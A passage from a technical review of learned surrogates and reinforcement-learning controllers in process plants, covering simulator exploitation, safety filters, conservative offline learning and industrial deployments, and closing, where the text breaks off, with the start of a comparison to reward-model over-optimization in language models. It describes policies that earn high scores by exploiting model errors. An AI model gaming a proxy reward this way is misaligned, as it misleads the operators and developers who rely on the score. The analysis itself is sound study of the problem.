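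$$\lVert r(w)-t(w)\rVert \le \kappa_h\sigma^2, \qquad \lVert\nabla r(w)-\nabla t(w)\rVert \le \kappa_g\sigma.$$

Shrinking $\sigma$ therefore makes the slopes accurate as well as the values. The vinyl acetate networks had no such guarantee for their slopes.

The optimizer then proposes a point within a second radius, $\Delta$, and the software runs the simulator at that point. If the surrogate and the simulator disagree by more than a tolerance, the software rejects the point and reduces $\Delta$. Otherwise it accepts the point if the objective improves enough, or if the disagreement is well below the tolerance, in which case it also tightens the tolerance. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the method either reaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions of the simulated problem, which may be only a local optimum, or stops and reports failure.

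The number of simulator runs depends heavily on the type of surrogate. On a test problem with nine variables, all of these surrogates led to the same answer:

| Local surrogate | Simulator runs | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50,412 | 35 days |
| Quadratic | 3,012 | 50 hours |
| Gaussian process | 204 | 3.4 hours |
| Taylor expansion | 14 | 14 minutes |

These checks remove the surrogate's errors but not the simulator's. If the simulator leaves out a side reaction, no check against it will reveal the omission. Running the same checks on the plant itself also removes the simulator's errors, as in the trust-region version of modifier adaptation, but each check then takes production time.

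How the optimizer uses a network can matter more than how well the network fits. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this on 117 unconstrained mathematical problems. Their basic solver reached high accuracy on 67 of them. It did so on 84 when a network proposed extra points and the solver used the true function to decide whether to accept them, but on only 65 when the network's slopes replaced the solver's own estimates.

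When the network was trained without slope data, the share of its proposals accepted after checking against the true function fell from 70% to 15%. The network also helped only when the basic solver was weak. A stronger solver solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the network.

A surrogate's optimum can also be a starting point for optimizing the detailed equations. *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns* (2025) found column designs with fewer stages this way than 100 random starts had produced.

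*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) addresses the case where only a fixed set of data is available. Its method fits a new local model at every step and keeps the optimizer within the convex hull of the nearby data. In an example with two inputs, three successive steps used 66, 30 and 30 data points and exceeded the true limit by 0.141, 0.032 and 0.020, so the violation shrank but did not disappear. Without new measurements, the method can't reject a bad step or improve its local model by taking samples closer together.

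### When the plant changes after training

A validity domain can miss changes in quantities it doesn't include. In the adsorption unit of Rebello and colleagues, the network's inputs did not include feed composition or the adsorbent's age. A jump in the feed's carbon dioxide cut methane purity from 92.3% to 76.9% while the set points stayed the same, so checking the network's inputs would not have revealed the problem.

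The software instead compared the plant's purity $y_i$ in each cycle with the purity $r$ reached after the last optimization, and added up the relative shortfalls:

$$I = \sum_i \max\left(0, \frac{r-y_i}{r}\right).$$

Retraining starts when $I$ reaches 0.20. It started 21 cycles after the feed change, because the software ignored the first 15 cycles and then waited for five consecutive cycles above the threshold. The researchers tried 45 new combinations of inputs within 40% of the current ones, and the unit settled in 43 of them. Retraining on these samples led to an operating point with a purity of 90.3%, just above the 90% limit. The main change was to shorten the feed step by 31%, which let less carbon dioxide into the adsorbent bed per cycle.

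Collecting these 45 samples on a real unit would take more than six days if each sample took 16 cycles of about 13 minutes to settle. Some of the product might miss its specification during that time. The simulation also started every sample from the same saved state, which isn't possible on a real unit.

In another simulation, the adsorbent gradually lost half its capacity over 160 cycles. Retraining started after 47 cycles, about 65 cycles before the old set points would have violated the limit. At that point, 85% of the capacity was left and purity was 91.8%. The researchers compared two ways of collecting new data.

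With the samples spread across the remaining range of capacities, the new set points gave a purity of 98.3% at first. Purity then fell as the adsorbent aged, stayed below 90% for the last 44 cycles and ended at 88.6%.

With all the samples taken at the final capacity, purity fell below the limit for one cycle during the move to the new set points, then stayed at or above 92.4%. Final methane output was about 2% lower than with the other set points.

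To take samples at the final capacity, engineers would need to know that capacity in advance. Because the plant would not yet have reached it, the data would have to come from a detailed simulator or a unit with older adsorbent. The simulated ageing was also very fast, with all 160 cycles taking less than a day and a half. If the adsorbent lost capacity over months, engineers could retrain the network several times, each time allowing only for the ageing expected before the next retraining. If they could estimate the capacity from plant measurements, they could make it an input to the network, which would then no longer average over different ages.

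## Do reinforcement-learning policies exploit errors in plant simulators?

A neural network can also replace the controller rather than the model. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that turns measurements directly into actions such as valve positions, by trying many actions and favouring those that lead to high rewards. Few companies would let an untrained network experiment on a running plant, so training usually takes place on a simulator. The policy can then earn high rewards by relying on the simulator's errors. Theory and simulated experiments support this, but there is little direct evidence from real plants.

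### Training is a search over policies

At each step $t$, the policy $\pi$ reads the plant's state $x_t$, chooses an action $u_t = \pi(x_t)$ and receives a reward $r_t$, such as profit minus penalties. Training looks for the policy with the highest simulated return:

$$\max_\pi \; \hat J(\pi), \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one and gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100.

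The training algorithm repeatedly runs the simulator and adjusts the network to raise the return. Like an optimizer that compares predicted profits, it therefore favours candidates whose performance the model overestimates. An optimizer chooses only a few set points, whereas a policy specifies an action for every state, so training has many more ways to find errors that raise the return. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*.

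### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far the simulated return can be from the real one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Suppose also that its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon_T$ in total, which means that a share $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place. For any fixed policy, the standard bound is

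$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term has the square because a wrong transition affects all later rewards as well as the next one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the effect, since it can count more misplaced probability than exists. They prove the tightest possible bound:

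$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

Suppose a plant receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and the simulator omits a 1% chance per step of a breakdown that permanently ends production. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulated return is 100 and the real return is 50.3. The gap of 49.7 equals the tight bound, while the standard bound is 99. If the omitted chance is 0.1% per step, the gap is still 9.

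A policy selected by training can fall short of the plant's best policy by twice the bound, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the selected one.

These are worst cases. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy reaches in the real system, so errors elsewhere don't matter. But if a simulator is wrong in 1% of the recorded situations and the policy spends half its time in them, the average error is 50 times as large as it is across the records.

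Whether errors grow also depends on the plant's dynamics. Suppose a simulator predicts temperature 0.1 degrees too low at every step. If the plant damps any deviation by 10% per step, the simulated temperature is 0.9 degrees too low after 20 steps. If deviations instead grow by 10% per step, as they can in a reactor close to runaway, the simulated temperature is 5.7 degrees too low. For simulators without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound that holds only if deviations, after discounting, shrink from step to step.

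A policy on a real plant receives fresh measurements, so this error doesn't accumulate during operation. The harm occurs during training, when the policy uses simulated outcomes that the plant would not produce to learn which actions work best.

Jiang questions whether accumulation is the main problem. In theory, the gap grows only in proportion to the time horizon, which is about the best that any method based on one-step data can achieve. Jiang blames the usual squared-error training, which guarantees an accurate return only if the return varies smoothly with the state. Near a limit where a violation brings a heavy penalty or a shutdown, a small error in the state can change the return greatly.

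### States that the data never covered

A policy that improves on past operation moves the plant to new states, where a simulator learned from past data may be wrong. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) shows this in a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. The fluid initially circulates in four cells, and better policies merge them into two. A surrogate model trained on random actions could not predict the two-cell states. This error stopped policies trained on the surrogate from improving, but did not make them look better than they were. A surrogate trained alongside the policy predicted the two-cell states but was less accurate at the start.

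Several methods therefore retrain the model as the policy improves. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) trains policies on a surrogate of a water network, runs the best ones on a detailed hydraulic simulator, and adds the results to the surrogate's training data. Dann and colleagues search for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ the most, then correct the simulator for that policy. In their tests, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

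Both methods need new data from operating conditions where the model may be wrong. A detailed simulator can supply this data without risk, but on a real plant some of those conditions may exceed a limit.

### Three faults that look alike

A policy can perform poorly for reasons other than simulator error. The reward may be badly written, so that a high score doesn't mean good operation. Or the policy may fail to generalize and work only under conditions similar to those in training.

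| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | the simulator leaves out a side reaction, so the policy runs the reactor too hot | the score is high in the simulator and low on the plant |
| Badly written reward | the reward counts tonnes of product but not purity | the score is high in both, but the product is poor |
| Failure to generalize | training covered only summer cooling water | the score falls in the simulator too, once it uses winter conditions |

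In *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a policy for building climate control let temperatures drift slightly outside the comfort range because the reward function allowed some discomfort in exchange for lower cost. A more accurate building model would not change this behavior.

A policy can earn less on the plant than in the simulator without having exploited the simulator's errors, because the simulator may overestimate the earnings of every controller. Suppose it predicts 1,000 dollars an hour for the existing controller, which actually earns 980, and 1,200 for the trained policy, which earns 1,050. The overestimate is 20 dollars for the existing controller and 150 for the policy. A difference like this suggests that training has favoured actions the simulator overrates, especially if it recurs with several policies and grows as training continues.

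### Why a penalty leads to the simulated limit

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms have no separate way to handle limits, so engineers subtract a penalty for violations from the reward:

$$r = \Phi(x,u) - \beta \max(0,\, g(x,u)).$$

This penalty is zero up to the limit. If profit rises towards the limit and $\beta$ exceeds the shadow price, the best simulated policy runs the plant exactly at the limit.

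In the cooling example, training on a simulator that underestimates the heat release leads to a feed rate of 80 tonnes an hour, which puts the real plant 4 megawatts over the limit. Raising $\beta$ from 40 dollars per megawatt to 4,000 changes nothing, because no violation occurs in the simulator at that feed rate.

If the simulator includes random disturbances, the policy learns to keep some distance from the plant's constraints. This margin covers the simulated disturbances but not the simulator's error.

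Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a cap on the average violation. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) consider this insufficient for most plants, which must stay within their limits at every step. For example, a cap of 0.1 degrees on the average violation of a temperature limit allows a reactor to run 10 degrees over the limit 1% of the time.

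### What the experiments show

The strongest process-control experiment replaces the simulator with a model learned from plant records. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) studied the start-up of a polymerization reactor. They fitted a model called a critic to data from 100 start-ups run by ordinary controllers with randomly chosen settings. The critic predicts the return from taking a given action now and then continuing as in the past. At every step, the software applies the action with the best predicted return.

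The critic explained 97.8% of the variation in returns on five start-ups that were not used to train it. But when the software simply maximized the critic's prediction, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. The recorded coolant temperatures all lay between 340 and 344 K, whereas the software could choose anything from 280 to 400 K, so the test did not measure the critic's accuracy for most of the available actions.

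With a penalty of three standard deviations for uncertain predictions, none of the 15 start-ups failed. The median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the records, so the penalized policies did not merely reproduce past operation. The 15 runs combined five critics with three sequences of measurement noise, and the plant was a simulation whose parameters never changed. The runs are therefore weak evidence about a real reactor, but they isolate the effect of maximizing a prediction because only the penalty changed.

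Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained policies on a simulated batch polymerization reactor and tested them on the same simulator. Of 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches. Only two of those violated limits in less than 5% of the observed states, the better one in 1.54%. Because the simulator had no error in these tests, the violations come from the difficulty of training. The 1.54% is probably optimistic, because Brandner and Lucia chose that policy for its low violation rate.

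Tests that deliberately make the plant differ from the simulator often use small differences. For example, *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* changes the reactor volume by 2.5%.

Some studies have tested simulator-trained policies on real equipment. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) trained a policy to swing up a pole on a laboratory cart, but the first version failed on the hardware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) had more success with a policy trained on a detailed simulator of a house. In the real house, without further training, temperatures exceeded the comfort range only briefly, in one zone and by less than 1 °C, although the simulator did not reproduce the sun's heat accurately. A house is a forgiving test because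 it warms slowly and a small violation does no damage.

Trials on real plants are rare, and a survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use. In water treatment, *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) used records from a real drinking-water plant to train predictions rather than a policy, because it had no accurate simulator of the plant. Bloor and colleagues also mention a distillation column whose policy learned from historical data. None of these studies compares a policy's simulated profit with what the same policy earned on a production reactor or column, so the size of the profit loss on real equipment is unknown.

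### Randomized simulators

Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of the simulator with different parameters. A policy that relies on an error in one version does badly in the others. The method assumes that the real plant lies within the range of versions.

Suppose engineers vary the heat release in the cooling example between 0.70 and 0.85 and allow no violations in any version of the simulator. A policy with a fixed feed rate then runs at 70.6 tonnes an hour. This is safe on the plant, where the true value is 0.8, but earns about 120 dollars an hour less than the best feed rate. If the range only goes up to 0.78, the policy runs at 76.9 tonnes an hour and exceeds the limit by 1.5 megawatts. A wider range of parameters would not help if the simulator left out a reaction.

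A policy loses less performance if it can infer from its measurements which version of the plant it is running on. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the policy the accumulated error between measurement and set point, which a PID controller also uses. According to the paper, accurate tracking over a range of parameters requires both this input and training on several models.

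The choice of which parameters to vary also matters, and the cart-pole study used a sensitivity analysis to make it. *Building2Building* (2026) applies the same idea to whole buildings. It trains across many simulated buildings instead of modelling each in detail, and assumes that the set includes the target building.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Chan and colleagues choose the action that maximizes

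$$\mu(x,u) - \kappa\,\sigma(x,u),$$

minus a small charge for large moves. Here $\mu$ is the predicted return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. This fails if $\sigma$ is small where the prediction is wrong, as with an ensemble of models that all share an error.

If the statistical model is right, the expected return of a single fixed action has a 99.87% probability of exceeding $\mu - 3\sigma$. But the software compares several hundred actions at each step and picks the one that looks best. Chan and colleagues point out that this probability is therefore not guaranteed for the chosen action, let alone for a whole start-up.

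Away from the data, $\sigma$ depends on assumptions that a test of fit hardly checks. A second critic with a different kernel fitted the held-out start-ups equally well. With this critic, staying near the recorded data at steady state also required a penalty of at least three standard deviations, but the temperature then settled 2 K away from the target.

The earlier version of the method, *HOFLON* (2025), used a different critic and penalized actions that a second network rated as unfamiliar. At one point in a start-up, this penalty varied by only 0.024 across the possible actions, while the predicted return varied by 247. Yet without the penalty, 4 of 15 start-ups failed. It mattered because it affected which action was chosen when predicted returns were nearly equal.

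### Conservative offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on records. Many methods estimate $Q(x,u)$, the return from action $u$ in state $x$ if the policy continues from there, by fitting it to

$$r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x', u'),$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The maximum tends to select an overestimate, which then enters the estimate for the previous state. With ten equally good actions and independent errors, each maximum is 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. At $\gamma = 0.9$, repeating this at every step raises the bias to nearly 14 standard deviations. New experiments would expose the overestimates, but offline learning has none.

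Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the fitting error:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_u e^{Q(x,u)} - Q(x, u_{\text{data}})\right].$$

Suppose the recorded action has a predicted return of 100 and an untried one has 105. The logarithm is then about 105, and the term is about $5\alpha$. Training reduces the term by lowering the predicted return of the untried action or raising that of the recorded one.

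The method works only if the records contain good actions and still describe the plant. If operators always stayed 10% below a limit, the records provide little basis for a policy that goes closer, even where that would be safe and profitable. If the catalyst has aged since the data were recorded, even the recorded actions may no longer be safe.

Testing a policy on old records before deployment is also difficult. The standard method weights each recorded run according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Bloor and colleagues note that most industrial controllers always respond to a given state in the same way. If the new policy responds differently, the recorded runs get a weight of zero and can't be used to evaluate it.

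### Back-offs tuned during training

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* trains a policy on a Gaussian-process model and penalizes it for violating a stricter limit as well as for visiting uncertain states. The initial back-off for a permitted violation rate $p$ is

$$b = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This margin is large because it holds for any distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. At $p = 5\%$ it is 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. The method therefore multiplies the margin by a factor between 0 and 1 and tunes that factor until the policy respects the limits as often as required.

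The tuning fits the back-off to the policy, which helps because a policy that corrects disturbances well needs a smaller one. But the tuning relies on the model's mean and standard deviation. If the model underestimates an impurity by 0.05 points everywhere, the tuned policy will meet its target rate in simulation but not on the plant.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the plant receives it and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest acceptable one. One type uses a control barrier function, which Bloor and colleagues list among the ways to guarantee limits at every step. Let $h(x)$ be the room left before a limit and $\hat f$ the filter's model of the next state. The filter solves

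$$\min_u \lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat f(x,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x),$$

so the plant may use up at most a share $\alpha$ of the remaining room in one step. If a reactor is 10 degrees below its limit and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the temperature may rise by 2 degrees in the next step, then by 1.6, and so on. With an exact model it never crosses the limit, whatever the policy does.

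If the filter's model underestimates the temperature rise by 0.5 degrees per step and the policy always tries to add heat, the reactor settles 2.5 degrees above the limit. At that temperature, the filter requires a predicted fall of 0.5 degrees per step, but the model error cancels this fall and the actual temperature stays constant. Requiring an extra 0.5 degrees of margin at each step would prevent the violation, but engineers would have to know a bound on the error. The filter also needs a measurement or a good estimate of the limited variable, and an available action that satisfies its condition. If the cooling valve is already fully open, there may be no such action.

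### Policies with less freedom

Engineers can also let the policy choose only the parameters of a control scheme they already trust. Brandner and Lucia's reactor normally follows a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as ramping up the feed until the total mass reaches a set value, while PID controllers hold the temperature. Their policy chose the 14 numbers in the recipe, including temperature set points and controller settings. The three best policies, one for each version of the reward, violated no limits in the 50 test batches. On average, they finished batches more than an hour faster than a manually tuned recipe did.

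Training only the recipe's parameters leaves fewer ways to exploit simulator errors, and the PID controllers correct some errors in the measured temperature. The approach assumes that every permitted combination of parameters is safe on the real plant and that the recipe's structure allows good operation. Brandner and Lucia based the recipe on the behaviour of an economic MPC with an exact model, which would not be available for a real plant. They did not test the approach with an inaccurate simulator.

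Training can instead adjust the parameters of an MPC, as Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni do. Their proof that a suitable objective exists requires the model error to be bounded and the optimal return to vary smoothly with the state. The MPC still plans to keep the plant within its limits, but it relies on its model to predict whether the plant will stay there. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) warns that if training also changes the model to raise the reward, the model's predictions may become less accurate. The controller is then less able to respect the limits, and it may violate them or become unstable while learning on the real plant.

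## How have plants that run learned controllers kept them from the limits?

Companies that let a learned controller run a plant have used other safeguards besides its training to keep the plant within its limits. They restrict the settings the controller can choose, leave the existing alarms and interlocks active, and let operators return to conventional control. They seldom publish how often these safeguards acted or how often the plant crossed a limit anyway.

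### A butadiene column in Japan

One of the best-documented cases is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam supply its energy. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional control.

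Nearly all the evidence comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the policy and sponsored the Control Global article.

The policy sets the two valves directly. It learned on a simulator that the companies built from the plant's design information, according to Yokogawa (2022), and from plant data, according to Control Global. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by a liaison council of three Japanese ministries, describes how the companies then tested the policy on a year of records from the real column. Such a test can show whether the policy recommends sensible valve positions, but not how the column would have responded to them.

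For the next six months the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and manually entered those they accepted, which showed how the real column responded while they could still reject a bad move.

The policy then ran the column unaided for 35 days in January and February 2022. Fixed rules limited its outputs, the interlocks stayed active, and the companies had planned what to do if the software malfunctioned. Operators could also stop the policy. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, and the column made no off-specification product.

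On their own, 35 days without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that caused a failure every 12 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of running that long without one. ENEOS Materials now reports more than four years of routine use without problems related to the policy. By the same calculation, the policy is unlikely to cause failures more often than once every 16 months on average, although the company does not define what counts as a problem.

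The four-year record is better evidence for a policy that engineers maintain than for one they leave alone. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same policy stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but in its later case study the company mentions a new version from April 2022, after a shutdown, and work on another. The record therefore doesn't show that a single policy kept working as the plant changed.

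Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use. The companies compared the policy only with manual operation, so the figure doesn't show how much a better conventional controller would have saved.

The column was also a fairly low-risk place to start. The policy moves only two valves, and the plant measures the liquid level, so errors in the simulator's prediction of that level soon show up. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff hope to reach 2%. Interlocks do not protect product purity, so the fixed rules and the operators have to.

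### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that began in 2016 by making recommendations to operators. The operators found that carrying these out took too much effort, so Google gave the system direct control of the cooling equipment.

Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict energy use and temperatures for many possible actions. The software discards low-confidence actions and those that violate the operators' list of constraints, then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own list of constraints. If the software violates a constraint or an operator switches it off, the usual rule-based control takes over.

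Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted that this would reduce the savings. This has the same purpose as a back-off but applies to the whole operating range rather than to a single limit.

Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Weather and equipment changes may explain part of the difference, because the baseline came from an earlier period.

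*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google's public description would also fit predictive control. Both kinds of controller are prone to the optimizer's curse, so the distinction matters little here.

A separate Google project controlled the fans and water valves that cool the air on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues used MPC with a linear model learned from three hours of random test adjustments. They kept each fan speed and valve opening within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and capped how much it could change every 30 seconds.

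Another model, trained on a week of ordinary operation, had 56 times as much data, but controlling with it cost about 7% more under similar conditions. The existing controllers had kept conditions on the floor so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of the fans and valves.

The learned model cut costs by 6% compared with the existing PID controllers when it used the same set points, and by about 9% when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. The comparison used about one day of data from each version of the new controller and a week from the old ones. When the cooling water was cold and the servers lightly loaded, the old controllers did better on the researchers' cost measure. Lazic and colleagues call for longer experiments.

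The 2026 review of earlier work in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that an offline reinforcement-learning system in a production data centre achieved savings of 14% to 21%.

### The Trane trials

The most carefully controlled results come from two sites where Google and DeepMind worked with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. One site was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the software, called BCOOLER, as similar to the data-centre system.

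BCOOLER could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. It had no accurate simulator to learn from, so it learned from the sites' own data and retrained every day. An ensemble of ten networks predicted energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach in the next 15 minutes.

The engineers wrote two kinds of constraint. The 59 constraints on the settings themselves, such as a minimum water temperature set point, needed no prediction, so the software could always obey them. The 24 constraints on measurements did need one. For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions $a$, the software calculated the average prediction $\mu_c$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ between the networks. It kept the action only if

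$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le c_{\max}$$

for every upper limit $c_{\max}$, with the signs reversed for lower limits. From the remaining actions it usually picked the one with the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ is energy use. In 5% of decisions it instead favoured uncertain actions that might save energy, in order to learn about them, but only among those that had passed the constraint check.

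Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F and the networks predict 44.2 °F on average. The software allows the action if the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.5 degrees and rejects it if the standard deviation is 1 degree. One standard deviation is a small margin. If the prediction errors were normal and had the same standard deviation as the networks' predictions, an action that only just passed this test would still push the water above 45 °F about 16% of the time. The sites could tolerate small violations of these limits, but a reactor often could not.

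Trane's rule-based controller remained as a backup. It took over if no action passed the checks, if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than the permitted amount, or if either team switched BCOOLER off. A person then had to turn BCOOLER back on.

Several things went wrong:

- The networks at first ignored the actions. The old controller had nearly always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so a network could predict energy use accurately without learning what any setting did. The team found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then preferred networks that passed these tests, even when their average prediction error was larger.
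- Facility managers had never had to write down every constraint. Some combinations left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and others ruled out actions that the old controller took routinely. The team had to relax them.
- Some sensors drifted, stuck or gave impossible readings.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. It set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read 45 °F, the upper limit. This was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2 °F over its limit and no check based on that sensor would have detected it.

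To measure the savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, even though Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand. At one of the sites, Luo and colleagues also found that the two controllers kept the plant within the measured constraints about equally often.

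Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer useful choices when equipment is close to its maximum capacity. The trials therefore provide less evidence about plants that make most of their money at full capacity.

Small trials can also overestimate savings (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026). The Trane trials avoided this problem by controlling each site's central chiller plant, but they were short experiments rather than lasting installations.

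### Refineries and a gas plant

Newer installations control larger units, but public accounts of them contain less detail. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation of Crude Oil* (2024) reports that ENEOS Corporation, the parent group's refining company, has run a crude oil unit at its Kawasaki refinery with learned software since January 2024. Preferred Networks supplied the software, so the system is separate from the one at Yokkaichi.

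Yokogawa (2025) installed several policies that together control the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The refining magazine PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) describes an Imubit policy that runs a debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids, at the Big West refinery in the United States.

| | Kawasaki | Fadhili | Big West |
|---|---|---|---|
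| What the software moves | 13 valves | acid gas removal, introduced in three phases | reboiler heat and reflux temperature |
| What it learned from | past process data, in a 2021 design | a plant simulator | a process model |
| Safeguards described | limits on outputs, a warning outside the training range and interlocks, in the 2021 design | the existing control system's safety functions | operators can take over |
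| Reported result | more stable and efficient than manual operation | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | recovery of lost profit margins |

The 2021 design in the Kawasaki column comes from the three ministries' summary, which describes a system that ENEOS and Preferred Networks were then developing. Its software was to label conditions outside its training data an "unknown field", which would in effect give it a validity domain. The developers also aimed to limit how often the software wrongly classified unfamiliar conditions as familiar. The summary gives no measured rate for that error.

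In *AI First Optimization and Control*, Imubit describes its general method as fitting neural networks to a plant's history and training a policy on them in millions of simulations. The company writes that this approach handles model mismatch, but the policy can still exploit errors in the fitted networks. The debutaniser application also relies on calculated estimates of some quantities, which may have errors too.

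The Fadhili figures are initial results. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats them and describes the evaluation as still under way. The same article reports a trial at a Japanese brewery, where software proposed a temperature schedule and the brewmaster reviewed it and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, which is still slow enough for a person to check every change.

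### Savings, margins and unpublished failures

A saving can come from better control or from a smaller safety margin. At Fadhili, amine absorbs the acid gases and steam regenerates the amine, so using less of both can leave more acid gas in the product. Steadier control may have let the plant use less without extra risk. Alternatively, the policies may simply have moved the gas closer to its specification. In that case, part of the saving came from a smaller safety margin, and operators could have done the same by changing a set point. Yokogawa's announcement gives no figures for the acid gas left in the product, so readers cannot tell which happened.

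How often the safeguards intervene also matters. Suppose a policy's output would open a valve too far for 200 hours a year, and a fixed rule blocks it each time. The plant has no violations, but only because of the rule. If engineers later loosen that rule to gain more profit, they can predict little from the old safety record. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that nobody had to take over during the 840 hours, but they don't say how often the fixed rules changed the policy's output.

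Published cases are also a selected sample. PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* mentions more than 90 closed-loop applications of Imubit's software alone, and companies have little reason to announce disappointing projects. Suppose ten projects each save 5%, but the measured savings have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The project with the highest measured saving will appear to save about 11% on average. A company that publicizes only that project will typically report more than twice the true saving, even if its measurements are reported accurately.

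## Is this the same problem as over-optimizing a reward model?

Developers of language models also optimize against a fitted proxy, usually a reward model, which is a network that learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers. Optimizing the score selects answers that the reward model overrates, just as a process optimizer selects operating points that its model overrates. The problems differ more in how people can correct the error. A company can usually measure a plant's profit soon after changing its operating point, but no instrument measures how good an answer is.

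### How developers build and use a reward model

People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\right)}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

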